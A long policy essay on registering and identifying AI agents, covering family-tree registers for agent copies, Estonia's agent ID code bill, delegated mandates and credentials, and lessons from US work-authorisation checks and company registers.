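*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme. Every copy or helper that an agent creates gets its own entry beneath its creator's, as in a family tree, with one responsible person at the top. That person decides beforehand how many copies an agent may make and which models they may run on, and software checks those limits before each copy is made. A revocation at the top of the tree also applies to every copy below.

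A family tree greatly reduces the need to choose a single unit. The authorities could cancel the fraudulent copy's entry at once, suspend the other two altered copies while they investigate, and leave the 997 unaltered copies alone. If the trader turned out to be running the fraud himself, they could revoke the whole tree. For this to work, the entries would have to record changes to each copy's instructions as well as its parentage.

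Merging is harder to record than copying. If the trader combines two of his own agents, he is still responsible for the result. If he and a rival combine theirs, two people are responsible for the new agent, and a customer with a complaint needs to know whether to sue one or both. The workshop's account calls for identifiers that can handle mergers but doesn't suggest a rule for them. Under company law, the surviving company normally takes over the debts of both. An equivalent rule for agents would keep both principals liable until one of them formally took over.

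The number of entries could also become very large. If the trader replaced each of his 1,000 copies every minute, he would create 1.44 million entries a day. Computers could probably handle that many, since browsers already check website certificates billions of times a day, but officials would never look at most of them. For short-lived copies, it may be enough for the principal to keep a log that a court can demand, with a public entry only for the agent at the top.

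Blycha and colleagues admit that their scheme cannot stop someone from copying an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, onto a computer outside the system. The tree would lack a branch for that copy, and nothing in the register would show that it was missing. A bill in Estonia avoids counting software by giving the number to a person's delegate.

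## Identity codes and delegated authority

The agent code in Estonia's bill is a number that links a person to whatever software acts for them. The code stays the same even if the person replaces the software. The number alone doesn't prove who is using it or give anyone permission to do anything.

### Numbers, keys and permissions

An identifier is a name or number that others use to refer to someone. A credential, such as a card with a PIN, lets that person prove that the identifier is theirs. A mandate is a record of who may do what for whom, and until when.

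A bank account number is an identifier. A customer can print it on every invoice because nobody can withdraw money with the number alone. To do that, she needs a credential, in this case her card and PIN. If she lets her bookkeeper pay bills of up to €500 until the end of the year, she has given him a mandate, and he uses his own card and PIN.

American social security numbers cause trouble partly because businesses have used them as both identifiers and credentials. Every employer needs the number, so it can't stay secret, yet a stranger who learns it may be able to borrow money in the owner's name.

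In Estonia, by contrast, a personal code identifies someone but is not enough to impersonate them. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), an essay giving the personal views of the government's former chief information officer, explains that every resident's eleven-digit code appears on invoices and class lists. An impersonator would also need the owner's ID card or phone, and the PINs.

State registries, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under this code, so their computers can exchange data without confusing two people who share a name. Estonians use their electronic credentials to identify themselves nearly 500 million times a year, or roughly once a day for each of the country's about 1.4 million people.

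People can also act for one another online. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her. Parents can see their children's prescriptions. A company can let one employee view its bank account and another prepare payments, while allowing only a board member to approve large ones. Ilves found more than 191 separate permissions he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone.

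Each of these mandates connects the identifiers of two people or organisations. Software has no identifier of its own, so its owner can't formally give it a mandate. In slides for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, privacy director Zoltán Précsényi also lists a "digital power of attorney" for AI agents as missing. He expects users, sellers and developers to blame one another when something goes wrong.

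### A tax return with a borrowed login

An AI agent today "usually has to become you", according to The Next Web's *Estonia wants to give every AI agent its own ID number*. For example, a furniture maker in Tartu, Estonia, who wants an agent to prepare his income tax return might log in to the tax authority's website with his phone and PIN, then let the agent control his browser.

The agent can now do whatever the furniture maker can do on the site. It needs to see only his income for last year, but it can also open his older returns and change the bank account that receives his refund. If he also handles his mother's taxes, it can open her returns.

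Suppose a taxpayer's agent files his return with a €3,000 deduction to which he has no right. The tax authority's log attributes the claim to him. He will have to pay the missing tax in any case, but the penalty may depend on whether he lied or was careless, and the log doesn't show which. A taxpayer who invented the deduction himself could just as easily blame his software.

The furniture maker would first register an agent code, and the register would link it to his personal code. He would then grant a mandate on the tax authority's website, allowing the holder of the agent code to read his income for last year and draft a return until the filing deadline. The agent would use its own credential to prove that it may use the code. The website would check the mandate before each step, so it would show the agent last year's income but refuse a request to change the bank account. The furniture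 maker would read the draft and sign it himself.

| | Borrowed login | Agent code with a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything the furniture maker can reach | Last year's income and the draft return |
| Whose code the log records | His | The agent code, with a link to him |
| Who can file the return | He or the agent | He alone |
| How he stops the agent | He ends the session or changes his PIN | He withdraws the mandate and keeps his own access |

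The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) is working on the tax authority's side of such a transaction. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project, due to run from May 2026 to April 2028, on how public services can verify an agent's authority. RIA wants services to treat reading information, taking action and signing separately. The agent should need one permission to read the furniture maker's income and another to file anything, and he may still have to sign what it files.

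A mandate can keep an agent within its powers, but it can't make the agent use them well. If the furniture maker had also allowed the agent to file, the false deduction would have gone through as before, though the log would at least show that software had filed it.

### From announcement to bill

Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed digital identities for AI agents on 17 June 2026, after a meeting of his AI advisory board. In *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the government promised "AI ID codes" for agents acting on behalf of people, companies or organisations. An owner could, for example, restrict an agent to viewing data or allow it to draw up payments within a financial limit.

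The June announcement dealt only with powers that an owner lends to software and can limit. Ilves states that Estonia is not now aiming to give agents new rights or legal personhood. Such rights would let an agent own a van or sue a customer in its own name. Many journalists and a former Estonian minister mistook the plan for something much bigger. Bloomberg's headline was "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", and the former minister wrote of the world's first official non-human member of society.

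The government had caused some of the confusion by promising agents "digital identities". Biometric Update's *Estonia's AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity* said that an AI agent was now an identity in Estonia. By October the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, was saying that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from the machines acting in their name.

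Vahtras's description is close to the design Ilves had set out in August, which Ilves calls a linked machine identity. It would have the same format as a personal code but come from a visibly different series, probably starting with 9, and a separate register would link it to its owner. Ilves credits the Estonian technologist Taavi Kotka with the reason for issuing only one per person, which is that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day and needs one separate identity to entrust to all of them.

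The plan has also narrowed from its original version, which would have let companies register agents too and let each person have several. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the draft now starts with individuals, who may have one agent each, and the government will review how that works before going further. This leaves out a good deal of commerce. Ilves's best example of delegation is an accountant who files a company's taxes, but a company could not get a code for software that did the same job.

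Having one code per person also makes it hard to give different programs different permissions. Suppose the furniture maker lets one program read his income for tax purposes and another spend up to €300 on flights. If he attaches both permissions to his single code and both programs use it, the travel program can read his income and the tax program can buy flights. He could avoid this by giving each program its own credential and tying each permission to one credential, but then somebody would still have to keep a list of programs.

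Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent the ministries 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that adopting it in that form could be dangerous, and advised them not to approve it. By the deadline, no ministry had approved the draft, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) in the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости. The bill becomes law only if the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passes it.

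### Whether a code could lower security

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to an ID card or its phone-based equivalents. He warned that overall security could fall if users gave broad authority to an agent with weaker security than that.

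The danger comes from the credential that lets software act under the number. The number itself is harmless because, like the personal code, it only identifies its holder. An ID card protects its owner because a thief needs both the card and the PIN. An agent that works through the night can't wait for someone to type a PIN, so the software has to hold the secret itself. If the secret is stored in an ordinary file on a laptop, anyone who copies the file can do everything the agent is allowed to do.

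How much this matters depends on the mandate. Suppose, using invented figures, that thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of taking over an agent that uses the furniture maker's login, and that they could then steal €20,000. His expected loss is €200 a year. With a separate code and a €300 spending limit, it would be €3. If a weak credential made theft five times as likely, it would still be only €15. But if he gave an agent with that weak credential full access to his accounts, his expected loss would be €1,000.

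Ansper's warning about weak credentials with broad powers is right. For someone who already lends out his login, a narrow mandate would probably be an improvement, even with a mediocre credential. But an official code may persuade people who would never have lent their login to use an agent for the first time, and they could then suffer losses they would otherwise have avoided.

Estonia could reduce the risk by setting default limits, since many users will otherwise click "allow all". It could also require stronger credentials for more sensitive powers, so that an agent could read a bus timetable with a simple credential but would need one as strong as an ID card to move money. RIA's principles include giving agents only the rights they need for a task. But its project is due to end in April 2028, so people may have codes well before most public services have a settled way to check what those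 codes allow.

### The technical pieces that exist

Websites can already give a program limited access to a user's account without the user sharing her password. When someone lets a calendar app read her email, the email provider asks her to approve and then issues the app a token, a string of characters that stands for particular permissions and usually expires. The app sends the token with each request. Most large websites do this with a standard called OAuth.

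Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* recommends moving agents away from broad access of this kind. It also recommends delegation that is explicit, limited and revocable, and records that follow an agent's actions from one organisation to another. It is safer to give the program a private key, a secret number it uses to sign each request. The website checks the signature with a matching public key, and a thief who intercepts one signed request can't sign another.

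*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates several tasks that the phrase "agent ID" tends to conflate. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. Certification backs up claims about how the agent behaves, and an ID, in the paper's sense, identifies one particular running agent. Estonia's code would do only the identity binding. The tax authority could use it to trace a return to the furniture maker, but not to check whether his software does arithmetic correctly.

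The payment industry has moved faster than governments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses digitally signed records, also called mandates. One contains the shopper's request, including limits such as a maximum price, and another contains the exact basket the shopper approved. Visa followed a month later with a protocol in which agents sign their requests so a shop can tell a recognised shopping agent from other automated visitors. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST was still asking for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to software agents.

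Delegation gets harder when one agent hands work to another. The furniture maker's tax agent might pass his receipts to a helper that reads them, and the helper's mandate should be narrower than the tax agent's, covering only the receipts. Tobin South, lead editor of a white paper on identity management for agents, considers existing tools largely able to secure current agents. The white paper leaves delegated authority among highly autonomous agents for further work.

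None of these schemes replaces the others. A shopper could have an agent code in Estonia, a signed payment mandate and an agent profile at Walmart, all for the same assistant. If the assistant started buying things she didn't want, she might have to withdraw its authority under each scheme separately.

### A register that conceals the principal

The workshop design that Hadfield and colleagues describe gives more weight to privacy than Estonia's code does. Each agent has a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In identity engineering, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty receives a different number for the same user, so two furniture shops could not compare their records and discover that one person's agent had visited both.

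The checks depend on what is at stake. A shop selling a €40 lamp for immediate payment can ignore identity. A shop making a €2,000 sofa to order might confirm that the agent has a registered identifier, which shows that a responsible person exists without naming them. A timber supplier delivering €50,000 of oak on credit could ask for particular entries in the agent's profile, such as the principal's name and proof that the principal authorised the order.

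Besides the model and the permissions, a profile could record which tests the agent has undergone, who approved its powers and what it is trying to achieve. Some of these entries deserve more trust than others. A principal can sign a permission with a credential that the supplier can check, but a statement of the agent's aim is only as reliable as the person who wrote it, because a swindler will state a legitimate aim, such as selling tables.

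A neutral third party could hold sensitive information in escrow. It would release some or all of the information only under due process of law, after an agent had caused harm. The workshop's participants thought industry could start building all this from existing standards, without a new statute or government agency.

The design that protects honest principals from curious shops can also shield a dishonest one from customers whose lost deposits are too small to justify seeking a court order. The registry could help these customers by forwarding their complaints and disclosing the principal's name if the principal didn't answer within, say, two weeks. This would expose some innocent people to nuisance requests, so the registry would have to ask for evidence of a transaction first.

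Pairwise numbers also make it harder to build a reputation. If every customer sees a different number for the same sales agent, one customer's warning doesn't help the next. Sellers who want to be trusted could use one public identifier everywhere, and customers might reasonably be suspicious of those who don't.

### The privacy objection

Hadfield and colleagues warn that agent IDs could expose sensitive information about agents and their principals, especially if central registries store it. They recommend collecting little data and setting clear rules about who may use it. If the furniture maker used agents for everything, a record of what they did under one code would show where he travels, which medicines he orders and how often he checks his bank balance.

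Estonia's code would probably add less to this risk than a similar number would elsewhere. Estonian institutions already file each person's records under one personal code, so the state could combine them without a second number. The new code would mainly add information about which acts a person had left to software. In a country with no universal personal number, such as the United Kingdom, a similar code would create a new way to connect people's records, so the workshop's design would suit that country better.

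Estonia has gone further than most countries in letting people see which state bodies have looked at their personal data, through its data tracker. According to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), the tracker now covers 22 databases, whose owners take part voluntarily, and has helped to uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. A bill that the government approved in November would amend the Public Information Act to extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including those of the police. People under surveillance would find out only after the proceedings had ended.

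A tracker of this kind would be a useful safeguard for a register of agent codes, because an official who looked up the furniture maker's code out of curiosity would leave a record that the furniture maker could see. It wouldn't show him what a shop or an AI company does with its own logs. Because it reveals a lookup only after it has happened, it is also better at deterring snooping than preventing it.

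### Who has to ask for the code

Estonia's bill would make registering an agent code optional, so it is weaker than the compulsory registration Friedman described. The furniture maker could leave his agent without a code and keep lending it his login. He would have a reason to register it if the tax authority offered more to agents with codes, or began to reject software that used a human's credentials. The second policy would be hard to enforce, because an agent's activity under a borrowed login looks much like the owner's.

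Under the workshop's design, counterparties in ordinary trade choose whether to check an agent's ID. For riskier activities, such as renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials, Hadfield and colleagues would consider making ID compulsory, as it is for people who open bank accounts. Such a rule works only if somebody asks for the ID, and a chip rental company that earns money from every customer would rather not turn one away. Employers who need staff have a similar incentive, but the law on work authorisation requires them to check.

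## Work authorisation: making those who hire do the checking

Since 1986, American employers have had to check that the people they hire have the right to work in the country. The Immigration Reform and Control Act, passed that year, was the first to penalise businesses that knowingly hire people without that right. Hadfield would similarly require anyone who deals with an AI agent to confirm that it is registered. Forty years of experience with employers show what such a duty can achieve and how people get around it.

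### The form and the database

When the furniture shop owner hires her assistant, they both fill in Form I-9. He declares whether he is a citizen or a foreigner with permission to work, and chooses which documents to show from an official list. A US passport is enough by itself. Otherwise he might show a driver's licence to prove who he is and a social security card to prove that he may work. She looks at the documents, signs a statement that they appear genuine and keeps the form in case an inspector asks for it.

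The 1986 Act did not stop unauthorised immigration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification* (2016), the unauthorised population fell to about 1.9 million in 1988 because many people gained legal status, but it had passed its earlier level by the early 1990s. Convincing forged documents were easy to buy. The Act punishes only knowing violations, so an employer who accepted a forgery in good faith had broken no law, and one who suspected a forgery could claim not to have noticed.

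Congress responded in 1996 by ordering trials of an electronic check, now called E-Verify. The shop owner types in the details from the I-9, and the system compares them with social security records and, for most foreigners, immigration records. It usually confirms within seconds that the assistant may work. For some documents it also shows the photograph on file, so she can compare it with the one on his card.

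If the details don't match, the system prompts her to check for typing errors and then issues a "tentative nonconfirmation". She must tell the assistant, who can contest it with the agency whose records don't match, and she may not dismiss him over the mismatch in the meantime. If he doesn't contest it, or can't resolve it, the system issues a final nonconfirmation and she is supposed to dismiss him.

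He can then apply to the shop next door, which may not use E-Verify. The Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification* reports that only 14 percent of American employers took part in June 2025. Ten states require all or most employers to use E-Verify, but every attempt in Congress to make it compulsory nationwide has failed.

British law puts more pressure on the employer. Under a 2006 statute, a business that employs someone without the right to work can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know, unless it made the prescribed check first. Since February 2024 the maximum has been £45,000 per worker for a first breach and £60,000 for a repeat. A foreign worker with a digital immigration record gives the employer a "share code", and the employer enters it on a government website with the worker's date of birth. The website shows the worker's photograph, the kinds of work allowed and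 the date the permission ends, if there is one. An employer who checks that the photograph matches the worker and saves the result has a defence if the worker later turns out to be ineligible.

The defence rewards honest employers for checking. American employers who use E-Verify have less certainty. In 2025 the police department of Old Orchard Beach, Maine, turned out to have hired an officer without valid work authorisation, although E-Verify had cleared him. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security, which runs E-Verify, called the police department's reliance on the system "reckless".

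### Why borrowed identities pass

The best-known estimate of E-Verify's accuracy comes from the research firm Westat, which evaluated the system for US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs it. According to USCIS's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation*, Westat analysed 9.4 million cases from 2004 to 2008, surveyed 2,320 employers, visited 109 and interviewed 424 workers who had received mismatches. The researchers usually couldn't find out whether a particular worker was authorised, so they estimated the error rates with a statistical model.

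For every 1,000 checks in the spring of 2008, the estimates were roughly as follows.

| | First answer: authorised | First answer: not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who were authorised | 931 | 7 |
| Workers who were not authorised | 33 | 29 |

E-Verify was right in 96 percent of cases, but a system that approved everybody would have been right in about 94 percent, because nearly all new employees are authorised. E-Verify exists to catch those who are not, and it wrongly confirmed about 54 percent of them. Westat's plausible range for that figure was 37 to 64 percent.

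Most of these workers passed because they used someone else's identity. E-Verify can establish that a name, birth date and Social Security number belong together and that their owner may work, but not that the owner is the man in the shop. If the assistant borrows his cousin's details and has a convincing card to match, every comparison succeeds. An invented number would fail, so the database gives people a reason to switch from invented identities to real ones.

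USCIS has since added passport photographs and some states' driver's licence records, so the 54 percent figure may be out of date. But the Maine case suggests the basic weakness remains, and the Migration Policy Institute still considers it the system's main failing.

A later Westat study found that about 94 percent of final nonconfirmations in the 2009 financial year went to people who were unauthorised. This doesn't contradict the earlier estimate because, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* (2019) warns, the two figures measure different things. The 94 percent figure covers only the people the system refused, not those it let through.

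### Lawful workers who get refused

In 2009 employers received about 191,000 final nonconfirmations, so an error rate of 6 percent means more than 11,000 authorised workers got one. USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* attributes many of these errors to employers who never told the worker about the mismatch or didn't explain how to contest it. If all employers had told workers about mismatches and explained how to contest them, almost 99 percent of final nonconfirmations would have been correct.

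Errors fall mainly on immigrants. In Westat's 2008 data, 2.6 percent of authorised workers born abroad initially received a mismatch, compared with 0.1 percent of those born in the United States. Social security records may still list a naturalised citizen as a foreigner. Some official forms lack room for long or compound surnames, and a name that two agencies spell differently can produce a mismatch. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted that such errors can look like discrimination even when nobody intended to discriminate.

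The overall rate of mistaken mismatches had fallen to 0.3 percent by 2010, and most people who contest a mismatch clear it up. But of 161 workers who discussed how their employers had reacted to a mismatch, 59 reported delayed hiring, delayed training, unpaid work or some other penalty. Employers may not run the check on applicants, because they could then quietly reject anyone with a mismatch. Of 42 employers who told Westat they didn't check applicants, 35 had at least one employee who said they had been checked as an applicant.

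An employer who wants to avoid trouble may avoid hiring people who look or sound foreign. Bohn, Lofstrom and Raphael (2015), in *Do E-Verify Mandates Improve Labor Market Outcomes*, mention earlier research showing that Latinos' hourly earnings fell just after the 1986 Act. The E-Verify database might reduce such discrimination by letting nervous employers quickly check whether someone is authorised to work. In Westat's survey, 17 percent of employers said that E-Verify had made them more willing to hire immigrants and 2 percent said it had made them less willing, though employers have an obvious reason to give the more flattering answer.

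### Employers who rarely pay

According to the Migration Policy Institute, the government arrested more than three times as many employees as employers in workplace operations from 2005 to 2023. In most years since 1986 it has prosecuted fewer than 15 employers. Civil and criminal fines averaged $33.6 million a year.

The institute estimates that more than 9 million unauthorised immigrants were working in 2023, though some of them held temporary permits. The fines average less than $4 a year for each of these workers. An employer who saves $1 an hour by hiring someone without papers saves about $2,000 a year. But the average fine understates the risk for a business that attracts attention, because a raid can take away most of its staff in one morning.

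Yet a duty to check can change behaviour even when the government hardly enforces it, as happened in Arizona. From January 2008 the Legal Arizona Workers Act required every employer in the state to use E-Verify. A business that knowingly hired unauthorised workers could have its licence suspended, and lose it after a second offence. By April 2010 prosecutors had brought only three cases, but the number of Arizona employers enrolled in E-Verify had risen from 300 in March 2007 to 38,000. Those employers were checking about half of the state's new hires.

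To estimate what would have happened to workers without the law, Bohn and Lofstrom (2012), in *Employment Effects of State Legislation against the Hiring of Unauthorized Immigrant Workers*, compared Arizona with a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average matched Arizona's employment figures from 1998 to 2006. For ordinary employment, California received about 85 percent of the weight. Surveys don't record whether people are in the country legally, so the researchers looked at Hispanic men who were not citizens and had no education beyond high school, most of whom were probably unauthorised.

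The share of these men in ordinary jobs fell about 11 percentage points further than in the imaginary Arizona. Their self-employment rate rose about 8 points more, roughly doubling. When the researchers ran the same test on other states, as if each had passed the law, none showed as large a fall in ordinary employment.

Self-employment rose because the law exempted independent contractors, so a builder could keep the same roofer by calling him a contractor. The data can't show how many workers were relabelled this way and how many lost their jobs and took odd jobs instead. Bohn and Lofstrom think the shift probably increased poverty among these workers' families.

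Many others left Arizona or never came. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Lessons from the 2007 Legal Arizona Workers Act* estimates that the law reduced the state's unauthorised working-age population by about 92,000 people, or 17 percent. The recession is unlikely to explain most of the fall, although the law took effect just as the housing market collapsed and put many immigrant builders out of work. Construction shrank about as much in neighbouring areas, and in *Did the 2007 Legal Arizona Workers Act Reduce the State's Unauthorized Immigrant Population?*, Bohn, Lofstrom and Raphael (2011) found no similar decline among Hispanic immigrants who had become citizens.

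### Taking on a bookkeeping agent

Suppose the shop owner now wants an AI agent to keep her books. A software company offers one for $40 a month. The agent would read her invoices and bank statements and pay suppliers up to $500 at a time.

Hadfield would require her to verify the agent's identity and registration before letting it start, but leaves the details open. Arbel and colleagues describe a suitable mechanism in their plan for A-corps. An agent would present a signed credential, and the other side's computer would check it against a national register in milliseconds. The register could also state what the agent has authority to do. The two kinds of check might look like this in the shop.

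| | The new assistant | The bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner is shown | A passport, or a driver's licence and social security card | A registration number and a signed credential |
| What she checks | That the documents look genuine and seem to be his | That the signature matches the register (her software does this) |
| What the state answers | That he may work, or that his details don't match | Whether the registration is valid, who is responsible for the agent and what it may do |
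| What she keeps | The I-9 and the result | The registration number, the time and result of each check, and the powers she granted |
| What happens after a mismatch | He keeps working while he contests it | It can read invoices but not pay them until the company corrects the record |
| When she checks again | When a temporary permit expires | Before each payment |

Her bank would still have its own reasons to verify who was giving it instructions.

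A signed credential is harder to steal than a Social Security number, but its owner could lend it. The software company could let an unregistered agent sign with a registered agent's key. The shop's computer would then report a match, just as E-Verify does for the man with his cousin's papers, and the shop would have no photograph to check the agent against.

But lending matters less here than in immigration. A work permit is meant to keep particular people out of jobs, so a borrowed identity defeats its purpose. Hadfield wants registration mainly so that the shop owner has somebody to sue. If the software company lends its registration to another agent, the shop owner can still find the company through the register, and the law could hold the company responsible for what that agent does. Lending would be a bigger problem if regulators wanted to exclude unsafe agents, and stolen keys would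 be a problem in either case.

Mistaken refusals could become more common than they are with people. An employer normally checks each new worker once, but the shop's software might check the agent 2,000 times a month. If 0.3 percent of those checks wrongly refused the agent, the rate of E-Verify's mistaken mismatches in 2010, six valid payments a month would stop. An outage would be worse. E-Verify was unavailable for more than a week during the government shutdown of October 2025, which delayed the confirmation of new staff. If every payment by every agent depended on a similar database, an outage would leave suppliers across the country unpaid. The shop should probably be allowed to rely on a recent check, perhaps for a day or two, though a bad agent could then keep working for that long.

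### Who would have to check

Hadfield sees an advantage in having counterparties do the checking. Under her plan for registering large AI models, commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, so sellers would have a commercial reason to register. The government wouldn't have to find every unregistered model itself, and foreign developers would also have to register if they wanted customers.

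Experience with employers partly supports this. Arizona got tens of thousands of businesses to start checking with almost no prosecutions, but about half of new hires still went unchecked, and many of the workers the law targeted moved into exempt work. A duty to verify AI agents would create the same temptation to use an exemption. The software company could say that it was selling bookkeeping services, so the owner was dealing with the company and not with an agent. That exemption does little harm if the company is properly registered and solvent, because the owner can already sue it. It would do more harm if sellers whose own owners can't be traced could use it.

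Businesses can also carry out this duty only if they know they are dealing with an AI agent. The shop owner knows that her bookkeeper is one, but she may not know whether the timber supplier who answers her emails is. The I-9 avoids a similar problem by covering every new employee, including citizens, so employers don't have to guess who is foreign. Asking every correspondent to prove they are human would be a much greater burden. A narrower rule could require agents to identify themselves and businesses to check any software they let into their accounts or records. When a business grants that access, it knows it is dealing with software, and a mistake could be expensive.

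Hadfield's 2024 proposal covers "anyone transacting with an AI agent", which would include a customer buying one chair. Employers can reasonably be asked to check work authorisation because they are businesses and don't hire very often. Consumers buy things every day and would mostly click through a warning. It would make more sense to limit the penalties to businesses, as Hadfield does for models, and to let browsers check for everyone else.

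Businesses worried about penalties might also avoid agents from small or foreign developers, even registered ones, much as some employers avoid applicants with accents. Those developers would lose business and customers would have less choice, though the agents would not be wronged in the way rejected workers are. A defence like the British one would help, because it would protect a business that had checked an agent equally well whether or not the agent was well known.

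### One permit and unlimited labour

A registration check modelled on work authorisation would not test competence either. The owner would need a test or a certificate to learn whether the bookkeeping agent pays the right supplier, and she might mistake registration for a certificate of competence.

Work permits can also ration labour, because a person cannot be copied and can work only a limited number of hours. If a country admits 1,000 foreign bookkeepers who each work 40 hours a week, it admits about 40,000 hours of bookkeeping a week. Registering one bookkeeping agent sets no such limit, because the company can run 10 copies of it or 10,000.

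Westat looked at how often the same social security or immigration number turned up in E-Verify, since a number that appears at many workplaces may be used by several people. But a successful bookkeeping agent would turn up at thousands of shops on the same day, so investigators would need other signs of a borrowed credential, such as requests from unfamiliar servers or for work that the agent doesn't normally do.

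### Protecting jobs from software

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has compared AI systems to migrant workers more directly than Hadfield does. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, recorded in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he predicted that every country would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants would be millions of AIs that can "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas". He said that people who worry about human immigration fear that newcomers will take jobs, change the culture and be politically disloyal. He doubted that all human immigrants do these things but was certain that AIs would. He expected most of the AIs to be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States.

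Harari asked leaders whether they would recognise AIs as legal persons and, if not, how they would prevent it. He did not propose work permits for software, but his comparison raises the possibility of using a permit to protect human jobs, which Hadfield's register isn't meant to do.

A government that wanted to protect bookkeepers would have to limit the amount of work agents do, for instance by capping how many businesses each may serve, or raise the price of that work. Limiting the number of agents wouldn't protect them. Some work visas require employers to pay the going wage so that foreign workers don't undercut local ones. The equivalent for software would be a tax that brought the price of the $40 agent closer to the cost of a person. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, suggested something similar in 2017, arguing that a robot that replaces a worker should be taxed at a level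 comparable to the worker's wages.

Enforcement would be difficult because software doesn't have to enter the country. If the tax applied only to agents operating within the country, the shop owner could send her invoices to a bookkeeping firm abroad that used the same agent. In this respect an AI agent is more like an imported service than a migrant, and countries control imported services through trade rules and taxes on the buyer rather than work permits.

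It is also uncertain how much local workers would gain. Bohn and colleagues found no sign that Arizona's law improved employment among the legal workers who competed most closely with unauthorised immigrants. Less-educated white men became somewhat less likely to have a job, although those who had one earned more. Bohn and colleagues also cite research across several states which found that E-Verify laws raised employment and wages among non-Hispanic men born in the US. This mixed evidence may not apply well to software. Immigrants rent homes and buy furniture, so local businesses lose customers when they leave, whereas an agent buys little apart from computing power. Excluding agents might therefore protect local workers better than excluding immigrants does.

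The moral objection to exclusion is also weaker. Being refused a job in Phoenix may leave a man unable to feed his family, a hardship that a bookkeeping agent doesn't face. The cost of excluding the agent would fall on its developer and on customers like the shop owner, who might have to pay a person $400 a month for work that software would do for $40. A large shop could afford that, but a small one might go back to keeping its own books, which wouldn't create a job for a bookkeeper.

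## Company registration: a name, an address and someone to sue

If the bookkeeping agent sends $500 to the wrong supplier, the shop owner will want the money back from whoever runs the agent. With an ordinary company, she could start by looking it up in a state register. The entry is usually short, and nearly everything in it helps someone sue the company.

### How the register helps a plaintiff

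Say she pays $6,000 in advance for oak boards from Alder Timber LLC, a company in the next state, and the boards never arrive.

A customer who wants to sue a company must first name the right defendant. A state refuses to register a name that another of its companies already holds, so it has only one Alder Timber LLC. If that name is on her invoice, she can identify the company even if the salesman she dealt with has left.

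Next she must deliver the claim, a step lawyers call service of process. A court won't normally proceed until the defendant has had proper notice, and people can avoid legal papers by being hard to find at home. A company must therefore keep a registered agent, who accepts papers during working hours at a street address in the state. Once the agent has them, the law treats the company as notified, even if nobody forwards them. If the company doesn't respond in time, the court can decide the case without it.

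The registered agent is often a firm that accepts legal papers for thousands of companies, typically charging each a few hundred dollars a year or less. One office in Wilmington, Delaware, has been the registered address of more than 200,000 companies. Accepting the papers does not make the agent liable to the shop owner.

Addresses go out of date, so most states require companies to file a report every year or two. A company that stops filing loses its good standing, and the state can eventually dissolve it. If the registered agent has resigned and the company hasn't appointed another, many states let a plaintiff deliver court papers to the secretary of state instead.

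The shop owner would also rather sue at home. If Alder Timber opened a warehouse in her state, it would have to register there too and appoint a second registered agent. A company that doesn't register usually can't sue in that state until it does, though others can still sue it. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which out-of-state companies that register there accept being sued there over anything. But just shipping boards to customers in a state doesn't usually count as doing business there, so an online seller can have customers in fifty states and register in one.

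As Hadfield points out, none of this requires the plaintiff to track down the company's owners. But if the company has no money, the shop owner wins a judgment she can't collect, because the owners of a company with limited liability normally don't have to pay its debts. Courts make exceptions when owners have used a company as a front for fraud, but she would then have to find out who the owners are, and the register often doesn't show that.

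### Companies that nobody can trace

A shell company has a legal identity but no real business. It can own property and open a bank account, and setting one up online costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Most shell companies are lawful, but criminals use them because an investigator who follows stolen money to an anonymous company can't trace it any further.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure their authorities can identify the people who really control companies. In practice, this depends mostly on corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for customers, because they can ask for a passport.

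In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies ask their customers for proof of identity. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Every consultant wanted lower taxes, limited liability and confidentiality, and nearly all asked which identity documents they would need. The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the ordinary version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Yemen and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned legal penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

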